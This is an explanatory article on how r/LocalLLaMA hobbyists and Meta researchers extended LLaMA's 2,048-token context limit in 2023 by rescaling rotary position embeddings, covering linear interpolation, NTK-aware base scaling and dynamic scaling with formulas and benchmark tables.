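# How r/LocalLLaMA posts extended LLaMA's context length in June 2023 and led to the YaRN paper

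## Why LLaMA models failed beyond 2,048 tokens

In June 2023, hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum, found that changing two or three lines of code let Meta's LLaMA language models read texts several times longer than those they were trained on. The user kaiokendev scaled the positions in a long text down to the range covered in training. Another user, bloc97 (Bowen Peng), changed one constant in the formula that encodes position, and emozilla (Jeffrey Quesnelle) made that change depend on the text's length. Peng and Quesnelle then wrote up the methods with Honglu Fan and Enrico Shippole in *YaRN* (2023), which appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

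### The forum and its limit

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the smaller ones could run on home computers. In March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov began llama.cpp, a tool that ran the models acceptably on ordinary processors and memory (*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, 2026). On 11 March, Willison guessed in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) that LLaMA would end up mostly as a proof that language models could run on consumer hardware. The next day, Artem Andreenko had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card.

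r/LocalLLaMA grew up around this. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied the forum's posts from 10 March 2023 onwards and found that members ran models themselves for privacy, for freedom from the content filters of commercial services, and because a machine they already owned cost little to experiment on. They also found that members often posted half-finished work, such as a model in only one size or a tool without an evaluation, and that other members picked it up and extended it. By 15 June 2023 the forum had 30,000 members. A moderator's post of that day, in an archive on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, described it as a "catchall" for news and discussion of local models.

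The models used on r/LocalLLaMA all had the same short context length, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can take in at once. LLaMA's limit was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words of English. *Breaking Out of the 2048 Token Context Limit in Oobabooga* (McKeag, 2023) described the effect in a program that hobbyists used to chat with local models. The background text, the greeting and the recent conversation all shared the 2,048 tokens, so a long character description left less room for the chat. The limit was worse for people who wanted to summarize documents. One member wrote on 15 June that "the maximum token length is often a limitation" and proposed training the model on the document itself, then asking for a summary from memory. He expected the model to make some things up and accepted that.

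### Attention and rotary position embedding

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the type of network LLaMA uses. Its central operation is attention, which passes information between tokens. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position $m$, it multiplies that token's query, number by number, with the key of each token at or before $m$ and adds up the products. This gives one score per token. The network divides each score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and scales the results so that they sum to 1. The results are the attention weights. The network multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds these up to get the output. LLaMA 7B has 32 attention heads in every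 layer, which each do this calculation in parallel with $d = 128$. The exponential magnifies differences in score, so a token whose scaled score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight.

The product of a query and a key doesn't depend on the positions of the two tokens, so the network has to get position information another way. LLaMA uses rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, an open research group, the aim is to make the score depend only on the distance between two tokens, not on where they are in the text.

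RoPE first splits the 128 numbers of a query or key into 64 pairs, numbered $j = 0$ to $63$. Each pair is a point in a plane, which RoPE rotates about the origin. For a token at position $m$, pair $j$ turns through the angle $m\theta_j$, where

$$\theta_j = b^{-2j/d}, \qquad b = 10{,}000.$$

The constant $b$ is the base. Pair 0 rotates by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair rotates more slowly than the last. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, so only the angles encode position.

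Now take a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$. In pair $j$ the query has turned by $m\theta_j$ and the key by $n\theta_j$. The product of two points in a plane depends on their lengths and on the angle between them, and the rotations have changed that angle by $(m-n)\theta_j$. Written out for all 64 pairs, the score is

$$a(m-n) = \sum_{j=0}^{63} \Big[ A_j \cos\big((m-n)\theta_j\big) + B_j \sin\big((m-n)\theta_j\big) \Big],$$

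with $A_j = q_{2j}k_{2j} + q_{2j+1}k_{2j+1}$ and $B_j = q_{2j}k_{2j+1} - q_{2j+1}k_{2j}$, where $q$ and $k$ are the query and key before rotation. The positions $m$ and $n$ appear only as a difference. A query at position 10 and a key at position 7 give the same score as the same query at 1,010 and the same key at 1,007.

The speeds differ enormously from pair to pair. A convenient measure is the wavelength, the number of tokens over which a pair makes one full turn:

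$$\lambda_j = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_j} = 2\pi\, b^{2j/d}.$$

For LLaMA 7B the formula gives these values:

| Pair $j$ | Angle per token (radians) | Wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 2,048 tokens | Turns in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 326 | 1,304 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 33 | 130 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 3.3 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.0032 | 1,987 | 1.03 | 4.1 |
| 41 | 0.0027 | 2,294 | 0.89 | 3.6 |
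| 52 | 0.00056 | 11,173 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 63 | 0.00012 | 54,410 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Within the 2,048 tokens of a training text, 41 of the 64 pairs (pairs 0 to 40) complete at least one full turn. The other 23 do not, and the slowest turns less than 14 degrees.

### Angles that training never covered

LLaMA models fail on longer texts even though their position scheme encodes only the distance between tokens. Peng and colleagues remark that this failure should, in theory, be quite surprising. In training, a LLaMA model never compares two tokens more than 2,047 positions apart, but in a text of 8,192 tokens, most of the later tokens have thousands of others further back than that. *LLM Maybe LongLM*, a later paper on the same problem, attributes the failure to these new distances, since neural networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data.

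Beyond 2,048 tokens, the slow pairs turn to angles they never reached in training. At a distance of 8,192 tokens, pair 63 has turned by 54 degrees, four times further than it ever did in training. A fast pair, taken by itself, produces nothing new at a distance of 5,000 tokens, because it has been round the circle many times and any angle it reaches there also occurred in training. Peng and colleagues add that a pair that never completes a turn has a different angle for every distance from the first token of the text, so a network could use it to work out a token's absolute position as well as its distance from other tokens. They presume that this happens but do not demonstrate it. If they are right, a token at position 5,000 is unfamiliar to the model regardless of how far it is from its neighbours.

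Chen, Wong and two colleagues at Meta gave a more mathematical explanation that same June in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (2023). They treated the attention score as a function of distance, a sum of 64 waves whose heights depend on the query and the key. That many waves can add up to almost any curve, including one that stays small from 0 to 2,048 and becomes huge afterwards. Using the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, they fitted a curve of this form to random points within the trained range. The fitted scores stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to 2,048 but went beyond 8,000 outside that range. The same problem appeared with almost every set of random points they tried.

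Cosine waves that nearly cancel within 2,048 tokens can stop cancelling at longer distances. The waves of pairs 62 and 63 are so slow that their values still differ by less than 0.01 at distance 2,048. If one has a height of 1,000 and the other −1,000, they nearly cancel, leaving about 9. At distance 8,192 their values differ by 0.12, and the same heights leave about 125. Training on short texts doesn't discourage such large heights, because they do little harm within 2,048 tokens.

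One extreme score is enough to ruin attention. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question at position 3,000 whose answer is at position 2,900. The answer is only 100 tokens back, well within the trained range, but in practice the model cannot find it, because the softmax weighs the answer's ordinary score against those of all the earlier tokens. Some 950 of these are at distances the model was not trained on. If one of them gets a score of 8,000, dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ only reduces it to about 700, and that token takes practically all the weight.

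This argument is incomplete because the curves were fitted to random points, not to the queries and keys of a working LLaMA model. Chen and colleagues also note that the scores don't have to explode. When they penalized large wave heights in the fit, the scores beyond 2,048 could stay about as small as those within. But they knew of no language model trained with such a penalty, and their measurements on the actual models leave little doubt that those models fail beyond 2,048 tokens.

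### What the measurements showed

The usual measure is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 7 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and if a model uses the preceding text, its perplexity should fall somewhat as that text gets longer.

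Chen and colleagues measured LLaMA 7B's perplexity on a test set of 100 books. It was 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of context and above 1,000 at every length they tried from 4,096 to 32,768. They compare that level to an untrained model's. Performance worsens well before the length doubles. airaria (2023) reported a perplexity of 10.98 at 2,048 tokens and 173.5 at 3,072 in *Extend context size without fine-tuning*, a code contribution to a Chinese version of LLaMA 7B.

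The obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small amount of data, in this case texts long enough to include the distances it has never seen. Chen and colleagues tried this with texts of 8,192 tokens, leaving RoPE unchanged. Perplexity no longer exploded, but the fine-tuned 7B model's perplexity still rose from 7.21 at 2,048 tokens to 7.34 at 4,096 and 7.69 at 8,192. More context made its predictions slightly worse, which suggests that fine-tuning had stopped distant text from disrupting the predictions but hadn't taught the model to use that text.

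Perplexity is a poor guide to that last question, because most tokens are predictable from the few sentences before them. Chen and colleagues therefore also used passkey retrieval, a test that Amirkeivan Mohtashami and Martin Jaggi had proposed a month earlier. The experimenter hides a random five-digit number in a long run of filler ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") and asks for it at the end. A model can answer only if its attention reaches back to the number. Chen and colleagues put the number at 32 evenly spaced distances from the end and tried each distance ten times. They defined the usable length as the greatest distance up to which the model succeeded at least 20% of the time. This standard is lenient, but a model is very unlikely to guess a five-digit number correctly twice in ten tries.

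By this test, fine-tuning had barely helped. The usable length of the 7B model was 1,792 tokens after 200 training steps, 2,304 after 1,000, and 2,560 after 10,000, against a target of 8,192. The test distances were 256 tokens apart, so the gain over the original 2,048 was only two increments, and Chen and colleagues saw no clear sign that progress was speeding up. Each step used a batch of 64 texts, so 10,000 steps came to about 5 billion tokens, on 32 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre processors. Training on that scale was out of reach for r/LocalLLaMA. That same month, a member was recommending Google's free online notebooks, which provided a single graphics processor with 15 gigabytes of memory.

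No one could simply replace LLaMA's RoPE with an encoding that copes with longer texts, such as ALiBi, because a model has to learn with such an encoding from the start, and Meta had already trained LLaMA with RoPE. The remaining option was to change the angles so that a long text would produce only, or mostly, angles that the model had already seen. The size of the change depends on the scale factor, $s = L'/L$, where $L$ is the trained length and $L'$ the extended one. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens means $s = 4$. Since the angle is $m\theta_j$, one can change either the position $m$ or the speeds $\theta_j$.

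## Dividing the positions: kaiokendev's SuperHOT and Meta's paper

kaiokendev changed the position $m$, though only after several other ideas had failed. He was training SuperHOT, a version of LLaMA for writing adult fiction, and wanted it to read more than 2,048 tokens. At first he tried to make the model extrapolate, that is, work at positions higher than any it had seen.

He gave short training texts random positions between 0 and 8,191, in ascending order, so that the model could train on high positions without long texts. Training seemed to go well, but the model did no better on long inputs. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length helped more. LLaMA 13B, fine-tuned on about 1,000 samples, could then continue a story from 2,800 tokens of context for at least a few sentences, but after some 300 tokens the output broke down into a string of "Journal" and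 "1." He also tried moving the training texts to higher positions in steps. This worked up to position 6,143, but in the next block the training error rose from about 2.4 to 49,155. He often couldn't tell whether the idea or his own code was at fault.

### From extrapolation to interpolation

He changed his mind after coming across a talk by Ofir Press, who had devised ALiBi. As kaiokendev understood him, Press suspected that models memorize how tokens appear at the particular positions in their training data, rather than learning to judge distance. If so, the solution was to keep the model away from unfamiliar positions.

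kaiokendev tried this on LLaMA 13B without any fine-tuning. He first restarted the count at 0 every 2,048 tokens, and the model stayed coherent well past 3,000 tokens, although it wrote gibberish around the points where the count restarted. Next he gave each position to four tokens in a row (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and so on). That worked better, but RoPE could no longer tell the order of the four tokens that shared a position. Dividing the ordinary positions by 4 solves this, because the four tokens then stand at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. RoPE has no trouble with fractions, since it only needs an angle, and one can compute $m\theta_j$ for any number $m$. He picked 4 because OpenAI kept raising its own context lengths by that factor.

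In the code this came to two changes. Programs that run LLaMA compute the cosines and sines for every position in advance, so he lengthened that table from 2,048 to 8,192 positions, and he multiplied the positions by 0.25. The angle for pair $j$ becomes

$$\frac{m}{s}\,\theta_j, \qquad s = 4.$$

Dividing every position by a constant, here 4, is called linear position interpolation. The token at position 2,048 gets the angles that position 512 had in training, and the last token, at 8,191, gets those of position 2,047.75. At a distance of 8,192 tokens, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by 13.5 degrees, about the most it turned in training, instead of 54. The model was never trained on tokens a quarter of a position apart, but it was trained extensively on distances of 0 and 1, and the cosines change smoothly between them.

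Dividing every position by 4 should help just as much if Press's hunch is wrong and the real problem is unfamiliar distances, because it also divides every distance by 4.

### How good the evidence was

Without fine-tuning, kaiokendev got coherent output near position 7,000. He still advised people to fine-tune, warning on SuperHOT's model card, *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context*, that the results "will not be that good without it". For his own fine-tuning, he used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. With his settings, he trained only roughly 3 million weights for a model of 13 billion, making three passes over 1,200 samples.

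He then put a passcode in the first 50 tokens of a text and asked for it around token 6,000, and the fine-tuned model repeated it. He and another user, turboderp, posted perplexity plots. The passcode test is better evidence than the plots that the model used distant text, but it was informal. Kaiokendev did not run a series of trials at many distances, and he acknowledged that he lacked the computing power for rigorous tests.

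His descriptions of the training also differ. In his write-up, he said that about 400 of the samples were longer than 4,096 tokens. On the model card, he gave the threshold as 2,048 and said he had trained "only" on 4K sequences. If the card is right, the model passed the passcode test on a text nearly 50% longer than any in its fine-tuning, which would be impressive, but it may have been trained at that length if the write-up is right. He also reported on the card that he had tested the model to 6K and assumed it would reach 8K. He did report success at 8K for a 30B version, on a card that TheBloke reproduced in *NousResearch's Nous-Hermes-13B GPTQ*.

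### Meta's measurements

Chen and colleagues tested the method rigorously in a paper released about a week after kaiokendev's post. They replaced position $m$ with $mL/L'$, which is exactly kaiokendev's change, since $L/L'$ is $1/s$. They applied it to LLaMA models from 7B to 65B and fine-tuned all the weights for 1,000 steps on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They used 32 A100 processors to extend the three smaller models to 8,192 tokens, and 128 A100s for the other runs. Even the smallest of these runs used about half a billion tokens, while SuperHOT's training used about 10 million at most, judging by its model card.

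On the 100 test books, the 7B model's perplexity was as follows:

| Context length after extension | At 2,048 | At 4,096 | At 8,192 | At 16,384 | At 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (original model) | 7.20 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 |
| 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 | – | – |
| 16,384 | 7.11 | 6.93 | 6.82 | 6.83 | – |
| 32,768 | 7.23 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 6.80 | 6.77 |

With divided positions, perplexity after fine-tuning falls as the context grows, whereas fine-tuning with unchanged RoPE had made it rise. The gains are small, but a few hundred steps were enough to get most of them. For the extension to 8,192 tokens, perplexity at full length was 16.10 before fine-tuning, 7.12 after 200 steps and 6.95 after 1,000. The 16.10 is consistent with what kaiokendev saw, since a model with that perplexity is much worse than normal but far from broken. When positions were divided by 8 instead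 of 4, perplexity before fine-tuning was 112.13, so fine-tuning matters more with a larger divisor.

In the passkey test, every extended model that Chen and colleagues tried could retrieve the number from anywhere in its new context, up to 32,768 tokens, after 200 steps of fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned with unchanged RoPE managed only 2,560 tokens.

The evidence for the longest extension is weaker than the table suggests. On a second test set, made up of mathematical papers, the 7B model's perplexity fell to 2.24 at 16,384 tokens and then rose to 2.48 at 32,768. The 13B model's perplexity also fell and then rose. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7B model with a 16,384-token context to summarize government reports, and scored the summaries by their overlap with human ones. The model scored 60.0 on single-word overlap, while two versions of CoLT5, a model built for long texts, scored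 58.7 and 61.3. It scored below both versions on the other two overlap measures.

### What "600 times smaller" means

Chen and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the upper bound for interpolation is at least about 600 times smaller than for extrapolation. This figure compares the worst-case attention scores under the two methods and does not mean that a context can be stretched 600-fold.

Write $h$ for the height of the tallest wave in the score, that is, the largest value of $\sqrt{A_j^2 + B_j^2}$. Training has shaped the scores at whole-number distances such as 100 and 101, so assume that those are reasonable. Now draw a straight line between the two. Chen and colleagues proved that the true score at any fractional distance in between strays from this line by at most

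$$\frac{d\,h}{32 \ln b} \approx \frac{d\,h}{294.7},$$

or $0.43h$ in LLaMA 7B. For extrapolation they took a bound from the paper that introduced RoPE. It limits the size of the score at any distance whatever, and they found numerically that it is never below $2dh$, or $256h$. Dividing one by the other gives $2 \times 294.7 \approx 589$, which they rounded to 600.

So one bound limits how far a score departs from a line, and the other limits the whole score. Both are only upper limits, and the actual values may be far lower. More importantly, the scale factor $s$ appears in neither formula. Dividing the positions by 400 gives the same bound as dividing them by 4, so the bound can't explain why perplexity without fine-tuning was seven times higher at $s = 8$ than at $s = 4$. Peng and colleagues likewise found the bound insufficient for predicting how models respond to a change in RoPE. The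 bound does give a reason why interpolation should disturb the scores less than extrapolation, but the main evidence for the method comes from the measurements.

### Who came first

kaiokendev published first, by about a week. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this in a paragraph headed "Concurrent work", where they wrote that they had learned of his blog post right before their release. They linked the r/LocalLLaMA thread and noted that LoRA fine-tuning seemed to work well too. As their own contributions they named full fine-tuning of models up to 65B and the theoretical explanation. There is little reason to doubt that they found the method independently, since nobody fine-tunes and tests four sizes of model on up to 128 processors in a week. On 27 June, kaiokendev added a note to his write-up saying that he was surprised by the coincidence and recommending their paper for its much fuller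 experiments. Peng and colleagues and EleutherAI later credited both.

Neither side claimed that the idea came from nowhere. kaiokendev credited Press with the intuition and pointed to earlier work on vision models. Chen and colleagues cited a 2021 paper on such models by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who cut an image into patches and learned a list of numbers for each patch's position. A sharper image has more patches, so they interpolated between the learned lists to fill in the new positions. Chen and colleagues interpolated the position itself, which adds nothing to train, and went further, to 16 times the original length. (They wrote 32 times, but 32,768 is 16 times 2,048.)

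### SuperHOT spreads

People could use kaiokendev's version immediately, because anyone could add SuperHOT's LoRA to another model derived from the same LLaMA. By 27 June, TheBloke had done this for at least 13 families of models, including Vicuna, WizardLM and Guanaco, and had compressed the results to fit home graphics cards. Users got a context of 8,192 tokens by setting an option called "compress_pos_emb" to 4, or 4,096 tokens by setting it to 2. TheBloke credited kaiokendev with the "original concept and code" and emozilla with model code that applied the scaling automatically.

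The research group LMSYS, which had made Vicuna, also used this method for two LongChat models, released on 29 June with a context of 16,384 tokens. LMSYS's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023) describes dividing positions by 8 and then fine-tuning on conversations, and refers readers to kaiokendev's blog for the reasoning. LMSYS estimated that fine-tuning cost about $300 for the 7B model and $700 for the 13B. The 13B model came close to GPT-3.5 at finding a number in a text of up to about 12,000 tokens, but its accuracy dropped as the text approached 16,000.

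llama.cpp took a little longer. A contributor proposed adjustable scaling in jxy's *Implement customizable RoPE* (2023), with kaiokendev's write-up first among the references. Gerganov wanted to wait, because new techniques were "popping up by the hour", and accepted the change on 15 July. The credit has lasted in at least one widely used program: in vLLM's *linear scaling rope*, a page of documentation for software that serves language models, the developers thank "the Reddit user /u/kaiokendev".

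### The cost for nearby tokens

Dividing the positions slows every pair by the same factor, including the fast pairs that help a model tell neighbouring tokens apart. In the LMSYS example, which divides positions by 8, tokens at positions 10,000 and 10,001 move to 1,250 and 1,250.125. Pair 0, the fastest, then turns by 7 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57. At $s = 16$, it turns by less than 4 degrees. The model has to determine word order from much smaller differences than it learned to use.

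Chen and colleagues saw signs of this on short texts. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, the original 7B model scored 76.1, while the versions extended to 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens scored 73.2, 69.8 and 64.7. The losses were smaller on other short tests, and Chen and colleagues suggested that BoolQ may depend more on close attention to word order. The training text probably accounts for part of the drop. When they fine-tuned the 8,192-token version on RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's own training data, instead of the Pile, it scored 75.5. But the three lower scores all came from models fine-tuned on the Pile, so the choice of text doesn't explain why the loss grew as the context was extended further.

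Peng and colleagues put the practical limit at a scale factor of roughly 8, beyond which outputs degrade even after fine-tuning. When they extended LLaMA 7B by a factor of 16 with this method, its score on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, fell from 35.7 to 25.9, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Three other ways of rescaling RoPE lost less on that test after the same amount of fine-tuning. Pair 0 had never needed slowing, because training had already covered all its angles.

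## Changing the base: bloc97's NTK-aware scaling and emozilla's dynamic version

Within days of Meta's paper, bloc97 proposed a way to extend the context that leaves pair 0 unchanged. His post on r/LocalLLaMA, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size* (2023), objected that linear interpolation, which SuperHOT and Meta's paper used, makes nearby tokens hard to tell apart. He suggested raising RoPE's base instead, so that each pair slows by a different amount. The change took three lines of code. He wrote that he "just derived this formula during lunch" and thanked the people behind SuperHOT for inspiring him.

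### The formula

The post gave no derivation, but Peng and colleagues later supplied one. The new base $b'$ has to meet two conditions. The fastest pair should keep its speed, and the slowest should slow by exactly $s$, as it does under linear interpolation. Any base meets the first condition, because pair 0 turns by $b'^{\,0} = 1$ radian per token whatever $b'$ is. The slowest pair turns by $b^{-(d-2)/d}$ per token, so the second condition is

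$$b'^{-(d-2)/d} = \frac{b^{-(d-2)/d}}{s}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b' = b\, s^{d/(d-2)}.$$

With this base, pair $j$ slows by a factor of $s^{2j/(d-2)}$, or $s^{j/63}$ in LLaMA 7B. For $s = 4$ the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900, with these effects:

| Pair $j$ | Slowed by | Turns in training (2,048 tokens) | Turns at 8,192 tokens with the new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 326 | 1,304 |
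| 16 | 1.4 | 33 | 92 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 41 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 63 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

bloc97 tried the method on LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning, using 40 prompts of more than 12,000 tokens from a collection of government reports. He compared linear interpolation at $s = 4$ with his own method at a setting of 8, which he called alpha and which takes the place of $s$ in the formula. He reported that both gave the same increase in context, but that perplexity suffered much less with his. At 4,096 tokens, he thought, the model didn't need fine-tuning at all.

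For fun, he also gave a 30B chat model most of Meta's paper, about 6,200 tokens, and asked questions about it. The model summarized the paper sensibly and correctly gave the number of fine-tuning steps as 1,000. When he asked how much smaller the interpolation bound was, it answered "2 - 29.7 * 10^(-6) times". The paper's figure is about 600 times. bloc97 also misread the 600, taking it as a limit on how far the context could be stretched before fine-tuning would fail.

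### The argument from neural tangent kernels

"NTK" stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory that approximates the training of a very wide network by a simpler statistical method. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) had used it in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* to explain a problem in computer graphics. For example, when they trained a small network to output a pixel's colour from its bare coordinates, it produced blurry images. According to the theory, the error in each component of the picture shrinks exponentially during training, but so slowly for fine detail that the network practically never learns it. When they first converted the coordinates into sines and cosines of several frequencies, including high ones, the network learned the fine detail too.

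RoPE resembles this, since it turns a single number, the token's position, into sines and cosines of 64 frequencies. Linear interpolation lowers all of these frequencies. bloc97 inferred that this would make the model lose fine detail, which in a text means the order of nearby tokens.

The comparison with language models is only an analogy. Tancik and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, with the sines and cosines as input. In LLaMA, RoPE rotates queries and keys inside every attention layer, and bloc97 was changing a model that was already trained. A theory about what networks learn easily doesn't directly predict how such a change will affect a trained model. Also, stronger high frequencies didn't always help in the original experiments. When Tancik and colleagues fitted networks to 32 points on a curve, strengthening the high frequencies kept reducing the error on those points,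 but the error on the rest of the curve was lowest at an intermediate setting.

The fast-rotating pairs had already covered every angle in training, so they never needed to be slowed. This is a simpler reason to expect the method to work, and it doesn't depend on kernel theory.

### Why the usable length falls short

The new base doesn't slow the moderately slow pairs enough. Pair 50 makes at most 0.24 of a turn in training. Keeping it within that range at 8,192 tokens would require slowing it by a factor of 4, but the new base slows it by a factor of only 3, so it leaves its trained range at about 6,150 tokens and reaches 0.33 of a turn by 8,192. Pair 41 leaves its range even earlier, at about 5,050 tokens, because it is the fastest of the pairs that never complete a turn in training, and the new base slows faster pairs less. By 8,192 tokens, 22 of the 64 pairs have gone past their trained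 range. Peng and colleagues acknowledge these "out-of-bound" values and say that $s$ has to be set higher than the extension one wants.

Pair 41 determines how much higher. It reaches its first new angle at $L \cdot s^{41/63}$, or about $L \cdot s^{0.65}$. With $s = 8$, that is about 7,900 tokens, which explains why bloc97 needed a setting of 8 to match linear interpolation at 4.

jxy, who added adjustable scaling to llama.cpp, found nearly the same lengths by trial. He tested LLaMA 13B models, whose attention heads have the same 64 pairs, and fitted a rough curve:

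| Base | First new angle, calculated (tokens) | Usable length in jxy's tests (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3,190 | 3,400 |
| 26,000 | 3,780 | 4,096 |
| 40,000 | 4,980 | 5,300 |
| 57,200 | 6,260 | 6,144 |

The two columns agree to within a tenth. The calculation is only a guide to where problems begin, because jxy called his testing limited and a few unfamiliar angles may do little harm at first.

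### Linear and NTK-aware scaling compared

Peng and colleagues later tested both methods on LLaMA 7B with ten long documents from a collection of mathematical texts. The unmodified model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 4.05.

| Method | $s$ | Fine-tuning steps | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0 | 4.36 | 3.90 | – | – | – |
| NTK-aware | 2 | 0 | 4.08 | 5.97 | – | – | – |
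| Linear | 4 | 0 | 7.09 | 6.39 | 6.18 | – | – |
| NTK-aware | 4 | 0 | 4.27 | 3.84 | >10 | – | – |
| Linear | 8 | 0 | >10 | >10 | >10 | >10 | – |
| NTK-aware | 8 | 0 | 4.64 | 4.27 | 4.24 | >10 | – |
| Linear | 16 | 0 | >100 | >100 | >100 | >100 | >100 |
| NTK-aware | 16 | 0 | 5.23 | 5.02 | 5.22 | 6.85 | >10 |
| Linear | 16 | 400 | 5.70 | 4.95 | 4.64 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | 16 | 400 | 4.39 | 3.92 | 3.73 | 3.21 | 8.49 |

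Without fine-tuning, linear interpolation damages the model at every length, including short ones. NTK-aware scaling does much less damage until the text gets too long, and then it fails abruptly. At $s = 4$ it is much better than linear interpolation at 4,096 tokens but useless at 8,192. A fair comparison uses settings that reach the same length, as bloc97's own test did, and his method does clearly better in it. At 8,192 tokens it scores 4.24 with $s = 8$, against 6.18 for linear interpolation with $s = 4$.

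bloc97 lacked the time and resources to fine-tune a model, but expected his method to "do even better with fine tuning". Up to a point he was right. At 16,384 tokens, 400 steps brought perplexity down from 6.85 to 3.21, well below linear interpolation's 3.97. But at 32,768 tokens, the length these models were meant to reach, it was 8.49 against 3.57.

After fine-tuning, the NTK-aware model was ahead of linear interpolation at every length up to half the target, so EleutherAI was too harsh in concluding that NTK-aware scaling is better before fine-tuning and worse after it. These figures also show that the method can be fine-tuned, although one developer in the llama.cpp discussion wrote that, as far as he knew, it could not be because training did not converge. The choice of $s$ better explains the failure at full length. With $s = 16$, the first new angles appear at about 12,400 tokens,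 and 400 steps were evidently not enough for the model to learn the ones that arise at 32,768.

### emozilla's dynamic scaling

Both methods also require choosing $s$ in advance. A large value makes the model worse on short texts, as the column for 2,048 tokens shows, and a small one makes it fail on long texts. emozilla offered a way round this soon after bloc97's post, in a thread titled *Dynamically Scaled RoPE further increases performance of long context LLaMA with zero fine-tuning*. His idea was to recompute the scale from the current length of the text, $\ell$:

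$$s = \max\!\left(1, \frac{\ell}{L}\right).$$

Up to 2,048 tokens, $s$ is 1, so LLaMA behaves as Meta trained it. At 3,072 tokens $s$ is 1.5, and at 8,192 it is 4. The model gets gradually worse as the text grows instead of breaking down at a fixed length. The rule also works with linear interpolation, but its combination with bloc97's base change, called dynamic NTK, became better known.

Dynamic scaling doesn't fix the shortfall, because the slow pairs still overshoot if $s$ is no larger than the extension. In measurements by Peng and colleagues, dynamic NTK scored 4.05 at 2,048 tokens, 5.97 at 4,096 and above 10 at 8,192. They nevertheless wrote that it works "exceptionally well" on models without fine-tuning, but the experiment they referred to compares the dynamic versions of linear interpolation and YaRN.

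The version in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running language models, can do better because it has an extra setting. Hugging Face's *Llama/GPTNeoX*, the code change that introduced it, replaces $s$ in the base formula with

$$\alpha\,\frac{\ell}{L} - (\alpha - 1).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is $\ell/L$. With $\alpha = 2$ it is 3 at 4,096 tokens and 7 at 8,192, so the slow pairs first reach angles not seen in training at about 4,200 and 7,300 tokens, respectively. They therefore stay within their trained range for the whole 4,096-token context and for most of the 8,192-token one.

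A changing scale also causes trouble with stored keys. A model generates text one token at a time, and programs normally store the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a program rotates and stores the key at position 1,000 while the text is still short. In pair 32, that key has turned by 10 radians. When the text reaches 4,096 tokens, $s$ is 2 and the same key should have turned by only 7. The stored key is then wrong by almost half a turn, and its score with a new query no longer reflects the distance between them. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend storing keys before rotation and recomputing the rotation whenever $s$ changes. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) mentions that keeping the scale fixed within one session takes less computation, but requires choosing it in advance again.

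The first Transformers version had a related defect. It recomputed its table of angles only when a text was longer than any it had handled before. A short text that came after a long one therefore got the long text's angles and lost the exact positions that dynamic scaling is meant to preserve.

*Jet-Long*, a method from July 2026, still uses a scale that adapts to the current length. It applies that scale only to distant tokens and leaves RoPE unchanged for nearby ones.

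### From the forum to Code Llama

In llama.cpp, jxy gave users separate settings for the base and the linear scale, citing bloc97's post for the base. For 8,192 tokens without fine-tuning, jxy suggested combining a base of 57,200 with positions multiplied by 0.75.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the description of the new option links to emozilla's Reddit thread for how the scaling methods behave, and comments in the code credit "the Reddit users /u/bloc97 and /u/emozilla". The developers dropped bloc97's fixed version before finishing, so the description refers to three methods but lists only two, linear and dynamic. Alibaba's Qwen 7B model also used dynamic NTK, according to Peng and colleagues.

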